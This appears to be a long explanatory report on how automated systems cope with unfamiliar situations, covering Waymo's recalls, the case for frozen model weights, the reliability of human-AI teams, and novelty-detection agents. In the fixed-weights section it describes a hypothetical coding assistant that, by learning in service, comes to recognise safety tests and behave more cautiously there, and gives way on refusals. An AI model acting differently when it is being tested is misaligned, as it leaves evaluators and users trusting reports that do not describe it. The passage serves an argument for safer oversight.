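In an earlier crash, in March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it was not designed to account for pedestrians outside crossings. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each change it discarded the record of her movement that would have helped to predict her path. The safety driver had been looking at a phone.

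Waymo's taxis have no safety driver. In an uncertain situation, a car can contact *remote assistance*, a person elsewhere who gives it information or advice while the car keeps driving itself.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. According to Fortune (2025), videos showed some Waymo cars stopping at dark lights with their hazard lights blinking and others stopping in the middle of an intersection, forcing drivers to swerve around them.

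Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's software already treated a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. During a power cut, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. But the software sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, a precaution from the early days of the service, and the power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road for a reply and added to the congestion.

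Waymo did not publish the number of requests or the length of the delays, but an invented example shows how quickly such a queue can grow. Suppose the staff can answer 10 requests a minute and usually receive 4. If a power cut raises requests to 15 a minute, the queue grows by 5 a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 10 minutes. Human drivers at the same lights each decide alone, so they do not share a queue. A driver who has passed three dark signals also expects the fourth to be dark and needs no confirmation.

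As the power cut went on, city officials urged residents to stay off the streets and leave them to the emergency services. Waymo then suspended its service, directed the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Within days it was sending the whole fleet an update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. A human driver would infer that there was a power cut after a few blocks. Waymo did not say when the update would be complete, and a fair test of it would need another power cut of similar size.

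### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped correctly and then drove on while children were still getting on or off. The road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), described one incident in Atlanta in which a car stopped and then steered around the front of the bus. It passed close to children getting off and continued down the other side, past the extended stop arm.

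Waymo gave the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software included a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had caused no known trouble with school buses until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After the release, the software sometimes treated a car that had detected a school bus and stopped for it as blocking the bus, and moved the car on. An improvement to one part of the system had changed how another part behaved. Editing a single fact in a network has similar side effects on a smaller scale.

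The first known event was on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo installed a repair in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The formal recall followed in December. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

The update did not end the violations. Most of the recorded incidents happened after it, so on 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced an inquiry into whether the update had worked (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Violations after the update may have a different cause from the earlier ones, and in at least one case a person made the decisive mistake.

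NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes that case. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on a wide street. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus on the other side of the road. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth vehicle passed. An agent in Michigan answered "No". The car drove past the extended stop arms, and the vehicle behind it did the same.

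Six vehicles passed the bus, and five of them were ordinary passenger vehicles. The software had identified the right question, but a person who only needed to look at the bus answered it wrongly. Human drivers clearly don't always follow the rule either, although one morning on one street is little evidence of how often they break it. Waymo's safety board reviewed figures on that before deciding on the recall, but the filing does not include them.

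### Floods, roadworks and a hidden police officer

Three more faults appeared in spring 2026. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed but drove on.

Waymo responded the same day by changing the maps and adding weather-related limits, but it did not repair the software. The changes were meant to keep its 3,791 cars off fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Such restrictions are quick because they require no retraining, but they work only if staff can predict where the water will be. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after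 construction zone incidents*. Waymo was still working on a final repair when it filed its report early that month.

Waymo had more trouble correcting how its cars handled roadworks. On 11 and 19 April, its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones, six times in all. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or put more weight on avoiding other hazards.

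Elliot Slade, a passenger in a Waymo car that entered a construction zone that month, told CBS News that he saw signs, lights and police ahead while the car sped up. He understood at once, as most drivers would, that the cones, signs and lights together meant the road was closed. Software that treats each cone as an obstacle to avoid can steer between two of them without a collision and still enter the closed road.

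Waymo took its cars off freeways on 19 May and began installing new software on 16 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, prioritized them over other hazards and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also let remote staff do more for a car that had entered a zone. Freeway trips resumed from 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the new version.

Even after the repair, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 south of San Francisco on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, an Associated Press report in The Straits Times. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard", and Waymo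 suspended its freeway service elsewhere. On 19 November, the company filed a new recall over closed lanes, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, as reported by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo had no remedy ready when it filed this recall.

The other recall filed that day, summarised in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, concerned a simpler lapse. On 8 May, a police officer directing traffic by hand signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction.

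A human driver would normally assume that the officer was still there and that the order still applied. The car needed to keep the signal in its estimate of the situation for a few seconds after the evidence had disappeared. This required no new concept, because the car had already obeyed the signal. Waymo finished installing the correction on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

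### Weeks to repair, days to copy

The table compares the time from the first known event to a correction in every affected car. It leaves out the power cut because Waymo gave no completion date for that correction.

| Situation | First event | Fleet corrected | Days | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 56 | Most recorded incidents came after the update |
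| Flooded fast roads | 20 April 2026 | 20 April 2026, by restricting trips | 0 | Service paused in two states in May |
| Freeway roadworks | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 79 | Cars entered closed lanes again in November |
| Officer's hand signals | 8 May 2026 | 6 November 2026 | 182 | Too recent to judge |

In all four situations, a human driver who realised the mistake could have corrected it in seconds. Most of Waymo's delay came before installation, while staff noticed a pattern, found a cause, and wrote and tested a change. Installing the school-bus fix took only 12 days.

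The great advantage of machines over human drivers is that one correction can be copied to every car. A driver who gets a ticket for passing a school bus may never do it again, but other drivers learn nothing from that ticket. Waymo's repair changed 3,067 cars, including those that had never encountered the problem. The fleet also gathers experience quickly. In October 2025 it was covering about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, which would take a person who drives 12,000 miles a year about 167 years. A situation that most drivers never see can therefore reach Waymo's engineers within weeks.

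The same copying spreads mistakes, as when the August release put the school-bus fault into every car that received it. Cars with the same software also tend to fail together when they meet the same scene. If seven human drivers each had a 1 in 10 chance of misreading a row of cones, and their errors were independent, all seven would misread it once in 10 million tries. Seven cars with identical software could all misread it on a single night. Human drivers' errors are not fully independent, since people follow the car in front, but the drivers do not share one set of predictions.

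Waymo's cars may still be no more dangerous than human drivers overall. In Axios's *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company says that, by its own comparison, its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) cites the newspaper's analysis of federal data, in which the crash rate per million miles is falling. Cars can have a good average and still handle rare events poorly, because ordinary miles make up most of the average. A driver who never gets tired or distracted could have fewer crashes than most people and still not know what to do at a closed lane.

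### The case for fixed weights

If a car could learn from each mistake on the spot, the delays in the table might shrink. Developers have reasons to avoid such learning even where technical obstacles, such as forgetting, can be overcome. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative described the main reason in January 2026. Evaluators test a model M and report on it, and the report is useful because users then receive M. If the model keeps learning, users receive M′, then M″, and the report no longer describes the model they are using.

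The argument uses an imaginary coding assistant that refuses to write malicious software when evaluators test it. After release, it learns from its users, and three things could go wrong:

- It talks to security researchers about weaknesses in software and becomes better at exploiting them, although nobody intended it to.
- It learns to give way when users object to a refusal.
- It learns to recognise the style of a safety test and behaves more cautiously there than elsewhere.

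An assistant that keeps learning in service could become less likely to refuse requests even without an attack. Suppose that 95 of every 100 users who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose, and that the assistant's weights shift towards whatever satisfies users. The assistant is then rewarded for giving way to those 95, and the other five benefit from the same habit. Nothing protects the tendency to refuse, because it is stored in the same weights that later learning changes.

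Constant retesting would not fully solve this, because a model that learns from every interaction also learns from the tests. Bad lessons are also hard to remove. An operator can delete a harmful document from an assistant's files, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a single lesson from a model's weights.

Waymo's recalls show a practical benefit of fixed versions. Engineers could trace the school-bus fault to a release with a known date, list every car running that release and replace it with a tested version. If the cars had each been learning separately since August, engineers would have had 3,067 slightly different systems to examine, and a repair that worked in one might have failed in another.

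The usual reply is that a fixed system gets worse too, because the world around it changes. The initiative accepts that frozen models go out of date, which is inconvenient for their users. But a changing world also affects what a safety test is worth. A system's overall failure rate depends on two things:

failure rate = Σ P(situation) × P(failure | situation)

Freezing the software holds constant how often the system fails in each situation, but not how often it encounters that situation. Suppose a car mishandles 1 in 10 closed lanes and encounters a closed lane on 1 in 10,000 trips. It fails on 1 trip in 100,000. If the company adds freeway service and the car then encounters closed lanes ten times as often, it fails on 1 trip in 10,000 with the same software. Waymo began freeway service in 2025, and its restrictions on freeways and flooded roads reduce how often its cars encounter difficult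 situations. The power cut made such situations more common across a whole city in one afternoon.

So a test of a frozen system can go out of date as road conditions change, but this is easier to manage than changes in a system that keeps learning. A company can often see that its cars are meeting more closed lanes, but it is much less likely to notice that a learning system has slowly become more willing to drive through them. This favours fixed weights with frequent, tested updates, at least until somebody can monitor learning as it happens. Tested updates can also go wrong, as the school-bus fault showed.

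The initiative suggests several ways to make continuous learning safer:

- Regulators could limit how far a model may drift from the version that evaluators tested, and require a new test beyond that limit.
- Developers could log what the model learns, or keep its safety behaviour in a part that does not learn.
- Researchers could check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each update, instead of testing only behaviour.

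None of these is ready for use, and methods for examining a network's internals mostly rely on the network not changing. The initiative also thought in January 2026 that large-scale continuous learning in leading models was still some way off.

### Rules on changing an approved system

In the United States, much of the regulatory control over driverless cars comes after a change has been made. Waymo installed its school-bus repair before filing the recall, and NHTSA opened its inquiry into the result about a year later. Under California's freeway ban, however, Waymo must show the state that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before driverless freeway trips resume there.

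Medical regulators can approve some changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application for a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they carry. For example, the maker of a program that reads X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it reaches a stated accuracy. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

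The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn in service. If the provider specified and documented a change at the first assessment, that change does not count as a "substantial modification" and does not require another assessment. Providers must reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. An amendment of July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

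The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative slightly overstates the case when it names the AI Act among the frameworks that assume a clear line between development and deployment, since this provision allows some later changes to be approved in advance. But advance approval covers only changes that somebody has thought of. A plan for Waymo's cars could include retraining on new kinds of traffic cone, with a test that each version must pass, but it could hardly have included the hidden police officer before anyone knew that the car would move off once he was out of sight.

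## How does the difference affect the reliability of human-AI teams?

Until a correction reaches a machine in service, somebody else has to catch its mistakes. An operator who can reconsider may make up for a machine that can't, but only by noticing the failure and acting in time. A simple model with invented figures shows how much depends on those two steps:

success = (1 − q)a + q[b + (1 − b)dr]

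Here q is the share of tasks that are novel, and a and b are the machine's success rates on familiar and novel tasks. When the machine fails on a novel task, d is the chance that the operator notices, and r is the chance of recovering in time after noticing.

Suppose that 2% of a delivery robot's tasks are novel, and that the robot completes 99.5% of the familiar tasks and 20% of the novel ones. Its operator notices 60% of the failures on novel tasks and recovers 70% of the ones they notice. The table gives the results for 10,000 tasks.

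| Situation | Failures on familiar tasks | Failures on novel tasks | Rescued by the operator | Remaining failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No operator | 49 | 160 | 0 | 209 |
| Operator, robots fail one at a time | 49 | 160 | 67 | 142 |
| Operator, seven robots fail together | 49 | 160 | 10 | 199 |

The operator cuts the failure rate from 2.1% to 1.4%. In the last row, seven identical robots meet the same obstacle at once and the operator has time to help only one, so r drops from 0.7 to 0.1 and the failure rate rises to 2.0%. Waymo's remote staff faced a similar problem during the San Francisco power cut.

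The model treats d and r as fixed properties of the operator, but both depend partly on the machine.

### Losing practice and losing track

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then supervises a machine through long quiet periods and takes over when something unusual happens, which is when the job is hardest.

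Manual skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. A former expert who has only been supervising may control the plant like a beginner. They also have trouble diagnosing whether a swing comes from the original fault or from their own clumsy correction.

Operators also need time to learn the present state of the process. Those about to take manual control might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant is doing. A supervisor who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

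The supervisor spends most of their time watching, which people do badly. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Making people write down the readings does not solve this, because they can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

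These effects could outweigh an improvement in the machine. Suppose engineers raise the robot's success rate on novel tasks from 20% to 40%. If the operator stays as alert and practised as before, failures fall from 142 to 119 in 10,000. But if the operator comes to rely on the better robot, so that d drops to 0.2 and r to 0.4, the team fails 159 times, more than with the original robot.

Bainbridge drew on earlier studies of process plants and flight decks, so her paper does not show how large the effect is with newer systems. *Teammates Instead of Tools*, a later study of people working with several simulated drones, found lower stress and workload and better overall performance at the two higher levels of autonomy. However, when participants could veto the agents' decisions, their own decisions and their detection of the agents' mistakes suggested complacency and a loss of awareness. More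 autonomy can therefore improve average performance while making the remaining failures harder to catch.

### Failures without clear signs

A machine that stops completely is easy to notice, but Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, suppose a controller keeps a water tank full, and the tank starts to leak. The leak grows by 1 litre a minute every hour, and the controller can supply up to 10 extra litres a minute, so the water level stays normal for ten hours. An operator who watches only the level sees no problem until the controller has no spare capacity.

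Failures in learned systems can also be hard to notice for other reasons. The CoinRun agents moved skilfully even while pursuing the wrong goal, and the web agent that kept an old starting point still produced a normal-looking comparison of travel times.

Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, updated Bainbridge's argument in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023). She adds that people have difficulty understanding AI systems and adapting to them, and that the systems' limitations are opaque. This opacity matters for d because operators who don't know where the limits are can't watch more closely near them. An operator who could recognise the robot's novel tasks would have to watch only those 200, rather than all 10,000.

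A shorter warning time lowers r even when the warning sign is clear. Bainbridge concluded that a system that can fail within seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the system if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For slower failures, a response the operator has practised many times can give the operator time to think.

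### Drone crews with a synthetic pilot

Nancy Cooke's laboratory in Arizona has used simulated drone missions to study how teams cope with disruptions. A navigator plans the route, a pilot flies the aircraft and a photographer takes pictures of targets on the ground. They communicate by text. For each target, the navigator has to send the details, the pilot and photographer have to agree on a height and speed, and the photographer has to confirm that the picture is good.

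In *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) compared 30 crews over five 40-minute missions. The pilot was a computer program in ten crews, a novice like the other participants in another ten, and in the remaining ten an experimenter who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moment. The program, called the synthetic teammate, was a hand-built model of human thinking with about 2,400 rules, not a trained neural network. The experiment is therefore evidence about partners with rigid behaviour rather than about learned systems in particular.

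| Average result | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Experimenters' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |

The synthetic and novice crews did not differ significantly in mission score or teamwork. The synthetic pilot's own score was significantly lower than the novices', and its crews took longer to get good pictures.

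In 120 trial runs with simple software partners, the synthetic pilot averaged 889, a higher score than the human novices'. With human partners it averaged 608, and its scores varied about three times as much as the novices'. The novices also improved between the first and fourth missions, while the synthetic pilot got worse.

Even these figures may overstate how well the program performed. In four of the 50 missions (8%), it stopped interacting with the crew altogether, even when people sent it clear and timely messages. The researchers treated those scores as missing and replaced them with statistical estimates. That may be reasonable in a study of teamwork, but anyone measuring reliability would count an unresponsive pilot as a failure.

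The missions also included unexpected events called *roadblocks*, such as the sudden appearance of a new target. In this experiment, the pilot's skill mattered more than whether the pilot was human. The odds of overcoming a roadblock were about four times as high for crews with an expert pilot as for crews with a novice. Crews with the synthetic pilot overcame fewer roadblocks than those with a novice, but the difference was not significant.

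### When the pilot is the problem

In a later experiment, the pilot was a source of disruption. *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience* (Grimm, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes 22 crews who flew ten missions over two sessions. A trained experimenter in another room acted as the pilot and imitated a computer program, which the navigators and photographers believed they were working with. This allowed the researchers to produce failures at planned times.

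Every mission after the first included an *automation failure* and an *autonomy failure*. In an automation failure, a screen stopped showing information such as height and speed. In an autonomy failure, the pilot misbehaved for seven minutes. It might keep asking for details it had already received, leave before the photographer could take a picture, or misread the required height. Someone then had to notice the mistake and send the right instruction. These are the two steps that d and r describe.

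*An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2019) reports that crews coped better with the screen failures than with the pilot's failures. It suggests that the pilot's failures were less obvious and took longer to identify, and that people may have trusted the pilot too much and themselves too little. As the missions went on, crews overcame more of the screen failures but fewer of the pilot's failures.

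Part of this difference may come from the experiment's design. In two of the three kinds of screen failure, the faulty screen was the pilot's, so the trained experimenter already knew about the problem and asked the others for the missing information. When the pilot misbehaved, the participants had to detect the problem themselves.

Excessive trust is probably not the whole explanation either. *Understanding the role of trust in human-autonomy teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019) used the same kind of simulation and found that low-performing crews trusted the agent less than other crews did. Trust also fell during the study, but a crew can distrust the agent without knowing what the agent has got wrong.

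Grimm and colleagues also measured how much each crew reorganised, using the variety of states in its messages, controls and aircraft. Crews reorganised least in routine flight, more when a screen failed, and most when the pilot failed. The increases were similar for low, medium and high performers. This fits poorly with the view that more successful teams adapt their communication more (Harrison, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *Communication Strategies in Human-Autonomy Teams During Technological Failures*), although the two studies measured different things.

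The speed of change may matter more than the amount. When the pilot failed, crews whose aircraft settled sooner also handled their targets more efficiently, with correlations of about −0.32 to −0.33, which account for roughly a tenth of the variation in efficiency. The correlations were weaker for screen failures, and some had the opposite sign. The researchers calculated 192 correlations, so about ten could be expected to pass the usual significance test by chance.

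The review *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* suggests that mixed teams may have a structural rigidity that human teams lack. The experiment with 22 crews can't confirm this because it included no all-human crews. The 2016 experiment did include them, but its results on roadblocks were inconclusive.

Training can help people deal with a faulty AI teammate. In *Training and Verbal Communications in Human Autonomy Teaming*, by Johnson, Demir and colleagues, crews that had received coordination training were more likely to overcome failures attributed to the agent's limited cognitive abilities. This was a little unexpected because, according to Grimm and colleagues, coordination training was meant to help with automation failures, while a separate course on how far to trust the agent was meant to help with the agent's own failures.

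### Who adapts to whom?

In the 2016 experiment, people had to adapt to the synthetic pilot before the first mission began. The researchers gave them templates for their messages and told them to avoid abbreviations, put everything about a target into one message and check their spelling. The program was unlikely to recognise a misspelling such as "haere" for H-area, the name of a place. A current language model would probably handle such a message easily, so people would have less of this adapting to do.

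Knowing what a partner needs, and when, is a different skill. Crews with a novice pilot asked each other an average of 14.2 questions in the first mission and 7.4 in the last. Cooke and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign that crew members were learning to send information before anyone requested it. Crews with the synthetic pilot showed no such drop, averaging 5.5 questions in the first mission and 5.8 in the last, though they had fewer questions to eliminate. These crews also gave fewer updates on their own status than the other crews and repeated their requests more often.

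Some of the adaptation came from people's expectations rather than the machine's behavior. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, every pilot was human, but half the crews believed theirs was synthetic. Compared with crews who knew the pilot was human, these crews gave the pilot more suggestions, liked the pilot more and felt their workload was lower in the later missions. They also planned ahead less and handled targets less efficiently. A fair comparison of human and machine partners therefore has to separate what the partner does from what people believe about it.

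A partner with fixed habits can still improve a team. The expert pilots in the 2016 study also worked from a script, yet their crews did best on every measure in the table and were the only ones whose mission scores improved with practice. The pilots' habits suited the task because they asked for each piece of information when the crew needed it. But these pilots were people who could understand an unusual reply, so a program with the same script might not have done as well.

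Once people have learned a machine's habits, changing those habits has a downside, even when the new version is better. Suppose a dispatcher oversees a robot that makes 1,000 delivery trips, 900 on dry days and 100 on wet ones. On its own, the robot completes 95% of dry trips but only 30% of wet ones. The dispatcher has learned this and steers it by remote control on every wet day, completing 90% of those trips.

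| Version | Robot alone | With the dispatcher's old habits |
|---|---|---|
| Old: 95% of dry trips, 30% of wet trips | 885 | 945 |
| New: 92% of dry trips, 90% of wet trips | 918 | 918 |

The update lets the robot complete 33 more trips by itself, but the team completes 27 fewer. The dispatcher still takes over in the rain, when the robot no longer needs help, and does not expect the new failures on dry days. The dispatcher could make up the loss by learning where those failures occur, but until then experience with the old version is misleading.

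A developer who compared only the robot's overall success rates would miss this effect. A separate check of the trips that the old version completed would reveal it. Waymo's school-bus fault showed that real updates can move errors in this way.

### When supervision adds errors

The formula at the beginning assumes that the operator never spoils a task the robot would have completed. But a person may misread an ordinary situation and take over unnecessarily. The robot completes 9,791 of its 10,000 tasks by itself. If the operator interrupts 1% of those and half of the interrupted tasks then fail, the operator causes 49 new failures, which cancel most of the 67 rescues. If the operator spoils more than about 7 in every 1,000 tasks the robot would have completed, the team is less reliable than the robot alone.

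Checking also takes effort. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help than without it, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

Whether supervision is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on how common novel tasks are. If they made up 10% of the robot's work instead of 2%, the same operator would rescue 336 tasks in 10,000 and could spoil nearly 4% of the tasks the robot would have completed alone before the team did worse than the robot. With no novel tasks, the operator in this model could only do harm. So an experiment that uses only familiar tasks can make supervision look useless or harmful, because it leaves out the tasks a person might have saved.

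## Which methods help with an unexpected task?

The operator can't watch every task closely, so the delivery robot would ideally detect new situations on its own, work out what has changed, and either respond or ask for help.

### Setting off an alarm

A system can detect novelty by comparing each prediction with what happens next and raising an alarm when the error passes a threshold. Suppose the robot predicts how far each short move will carry it. On familiar roads, its errors follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. On wet cobbles, the wheels slip and the robot falls 3 centimetres short of its predictions on average, with the same spread.

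| Alarm if the robot falls short by more than | False alarms, familiar road | Misses, wet cobbles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 15.9% of moves | 2.3% of moves |
| 2 cm | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 3 cm | 0.1% | 50% |

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real changes. The robot can lower both rates by averaging its error over four moves, which halves the spread. With a threshold of 1.5 centimetres, false alarms and misses both drop to about 0.1%. However, the robot then needs four moves on the cobbles before it can react, and the calculation assumes that errors on successive moves are independent.

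False alarms are rare on any single move, but with the 3-centimetre threshold and no averaging, the chance of at least one in 1,000 familiar moves is about 74%. An operator who had to answer each false alarm might start to ignore real alarms. Some surprises also don't matter, such as a familiar bridge in a new colour.

### Surprises that the designers did not choose

Developers who test their own system know which surprises are coming. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tried to prevent this in SAIL-ON, a research programme that ran from 2019 to 2023. According to its *SAIL-ON* summary, DARPA wanted machines that could cope with an adversary's unexpected actions, changing weather and unfamiliar terrain.

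*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. Ten teams built agents, six other teams built the tests, and a firewall kept the novelties secret from the agents' designers. The tests included Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds and image recognition, and covered eight types of novelty. The paper illustrates these types with chess, where the board might gain columns, captured pieces might return after a delay, or a player might have to capture one piece of each type to win.

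A trial had three stages:

1. The agent and a baseline agent, which had no means of adapting, learned the ordinary version of the task.
2. Both performed ordinary tasks until the evaluators introduced a novelty without announcing it.
3. The evaluators recorded whether and when the agent reported the change, and how well both agents performed afterwards.

A detection counted as correct only if the agent had raised no false alarm earlier in the trial. For recovery, the evaluators used two ratios:

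reaction = agent's score after / baseline's score before

improvement = agent's score after / (agent's score after + baseline's score after)

Suppose the baseline wins 80% of games before the change and 30% after it, while the adaptive agent wins 60% after it. The reaction score is 60/80, or 0.75, so the agent has regained three quarters of normal performance. The improvement score is 60/(60 + 30), or 0.67, where 0.5 would mean no advantage over the baseline. Evaluators also calculated both ratios for the first tenth of the tasks after the change to show how quickly an agent adapts.

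Holder and colleagues report general lessons from the programme instead of a table of recovery scores. Recovery did not depend directly on detecting the novelty accurately, and some agents kept performing well without adapting because their methods did not rely on whatever had changed. Agents that could describe a novelty did not adapt significantly better. So a system doesn't always need to notice and explain a change before it can respond. A robot that takes a new image and replans after every move may cross the wet cobbles safely without detecting them.

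### Repairing an explicit model

*A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) presents HYDRA, a framework for agents that plan with explicit rules and quantities, using a model that people can read. The agent measures how far the results of its actions diverge from the model's predictions. If they diverge too far, it repairs the model by searching for a change that explains the results.

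The warehouse robot that slid too far on the polished floor shows what such a search involves. Two repairs fit that observation equally well.

| Possible repair | Predicted distance from 2 m/s | Predicted distance from 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Friction is 0.1 instead of 0.5 | 2.0 m | 0.5 m |
| The brakes respond 0.8 seconds late | 2.0 m | 0.9 m |

A second test, starting from 1 metre per second, distinguishes between the explanations. If the robot slides half a metre, friction is the better explanation. An engineer can then read the new friction value and check it against the floor.

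Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models*, tested the approach on CartPole, in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced. They report that it dealt with one class of novelties very quickly and in a way people could interpret. A later version of the HYDRA paper, by Mohan and colleagues (2025), describes agents for a harder version of CartPole, a physics game called Science Birds and a task in Minecraft. Designers can write a good model of such settings in advance, but modeling a city street is much harder.

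The search can find only the kinds of changes its designers included. If they let it adjust friction and braking but not the speed of the floor, it cannot account for the conveyor belt, however long it runs.

### A world model that the agent can rewrite

An agent that writes its world model as a computer program can include a new quantity by adding a line of code. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) presents such an agent, built around Claude Opus 4.8 for the ARC-AGI-3 games, whose rules and goals players have to discover. The agent keeps notes in ordinary language, counts of each action's effects, and a Python program that predicts the next state of the game.

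Suppose a player has to walk through a maze. One cycle could go as follows:

1. **Hypothesis.** The agent notes that key 4 moves the player one cell to the right, and the program turns this into exact predictions.
2. **Test.** The agent uses the key and compares the results with the predictions. A mismatch stops its current plan, and it collects a few more related observations. After ten attempts, the player has moved six times and stayed still four times.
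3. **Rewrite.** The method assumes that nothing in the game happens by chance, so mixed results mean that the model lacks a relevant condition. A wall stood to the player's right in all four failures, so the language model adds a rule that walls block movement.
4. **Replay check.** The software runs the new program on every recorded move. If the program explains the four failures but gets one of the six successes wrong, the agent has to revise it again.

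The counts also guide exploration. For n observations, of which s show the most common result, the agent scores its uncertainty as

uncertainty = 1 − s / (n + 1)

This formula gives 1 − 6/11, or 0.45, for the ten attempts together. Once the agent separates open cells from walls, the scores fall to 0.14 and 0.20, and it can use its next moves on something it understands less well.

The program also contains a guess about the goal. The planner searches for moves that should achieve that goal, so a failed plan is evidence that either the rules or the guessed goal is wrong.

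OPINE-World scored 78.4% on the 25 public games and finished 20 of them, while Opus 4.8 alone scored 1.5%. The counts seem to have helped a lot, because the score fell to 58.2% without them. The agent then often repeated familiar actions and never discovered a rule it needed. Adding random exploration did not fully make up for the missing counts. But an earlier coding agent scored 63.7% in the same comparison, so comparing OPINE-World only with Opus alone makes its design look more distinctive than it is.

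Courtis and colleagues also changed the rules of one game to see how much code the agent would have to rewrite. When one object's behaviour changed, a program guided by the counts needed fewer edits than one written as a single block. The advantage shrank when later levels introduced new objects and relations, because these affected many parts of the program.

A program that had to reproduce every recorded move exactly would need a special rule for each random wheel slip on a real road. Courtis and colleagues acknowledge that handling random or continuous settings would require significant extensions.

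### Does the model have to be a program?

In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) tested which parts of such a system matter. He compared four versions of one coding agent on the same 25 games in June and July 2026. The first kept a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a working program, and the third was repeatedly told to simplify it. The fourth added a fixed program structure and tools for replaying recorded moves. All four could write and run short scripts at any time.

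| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Program added | Simplification added | Replay tools added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

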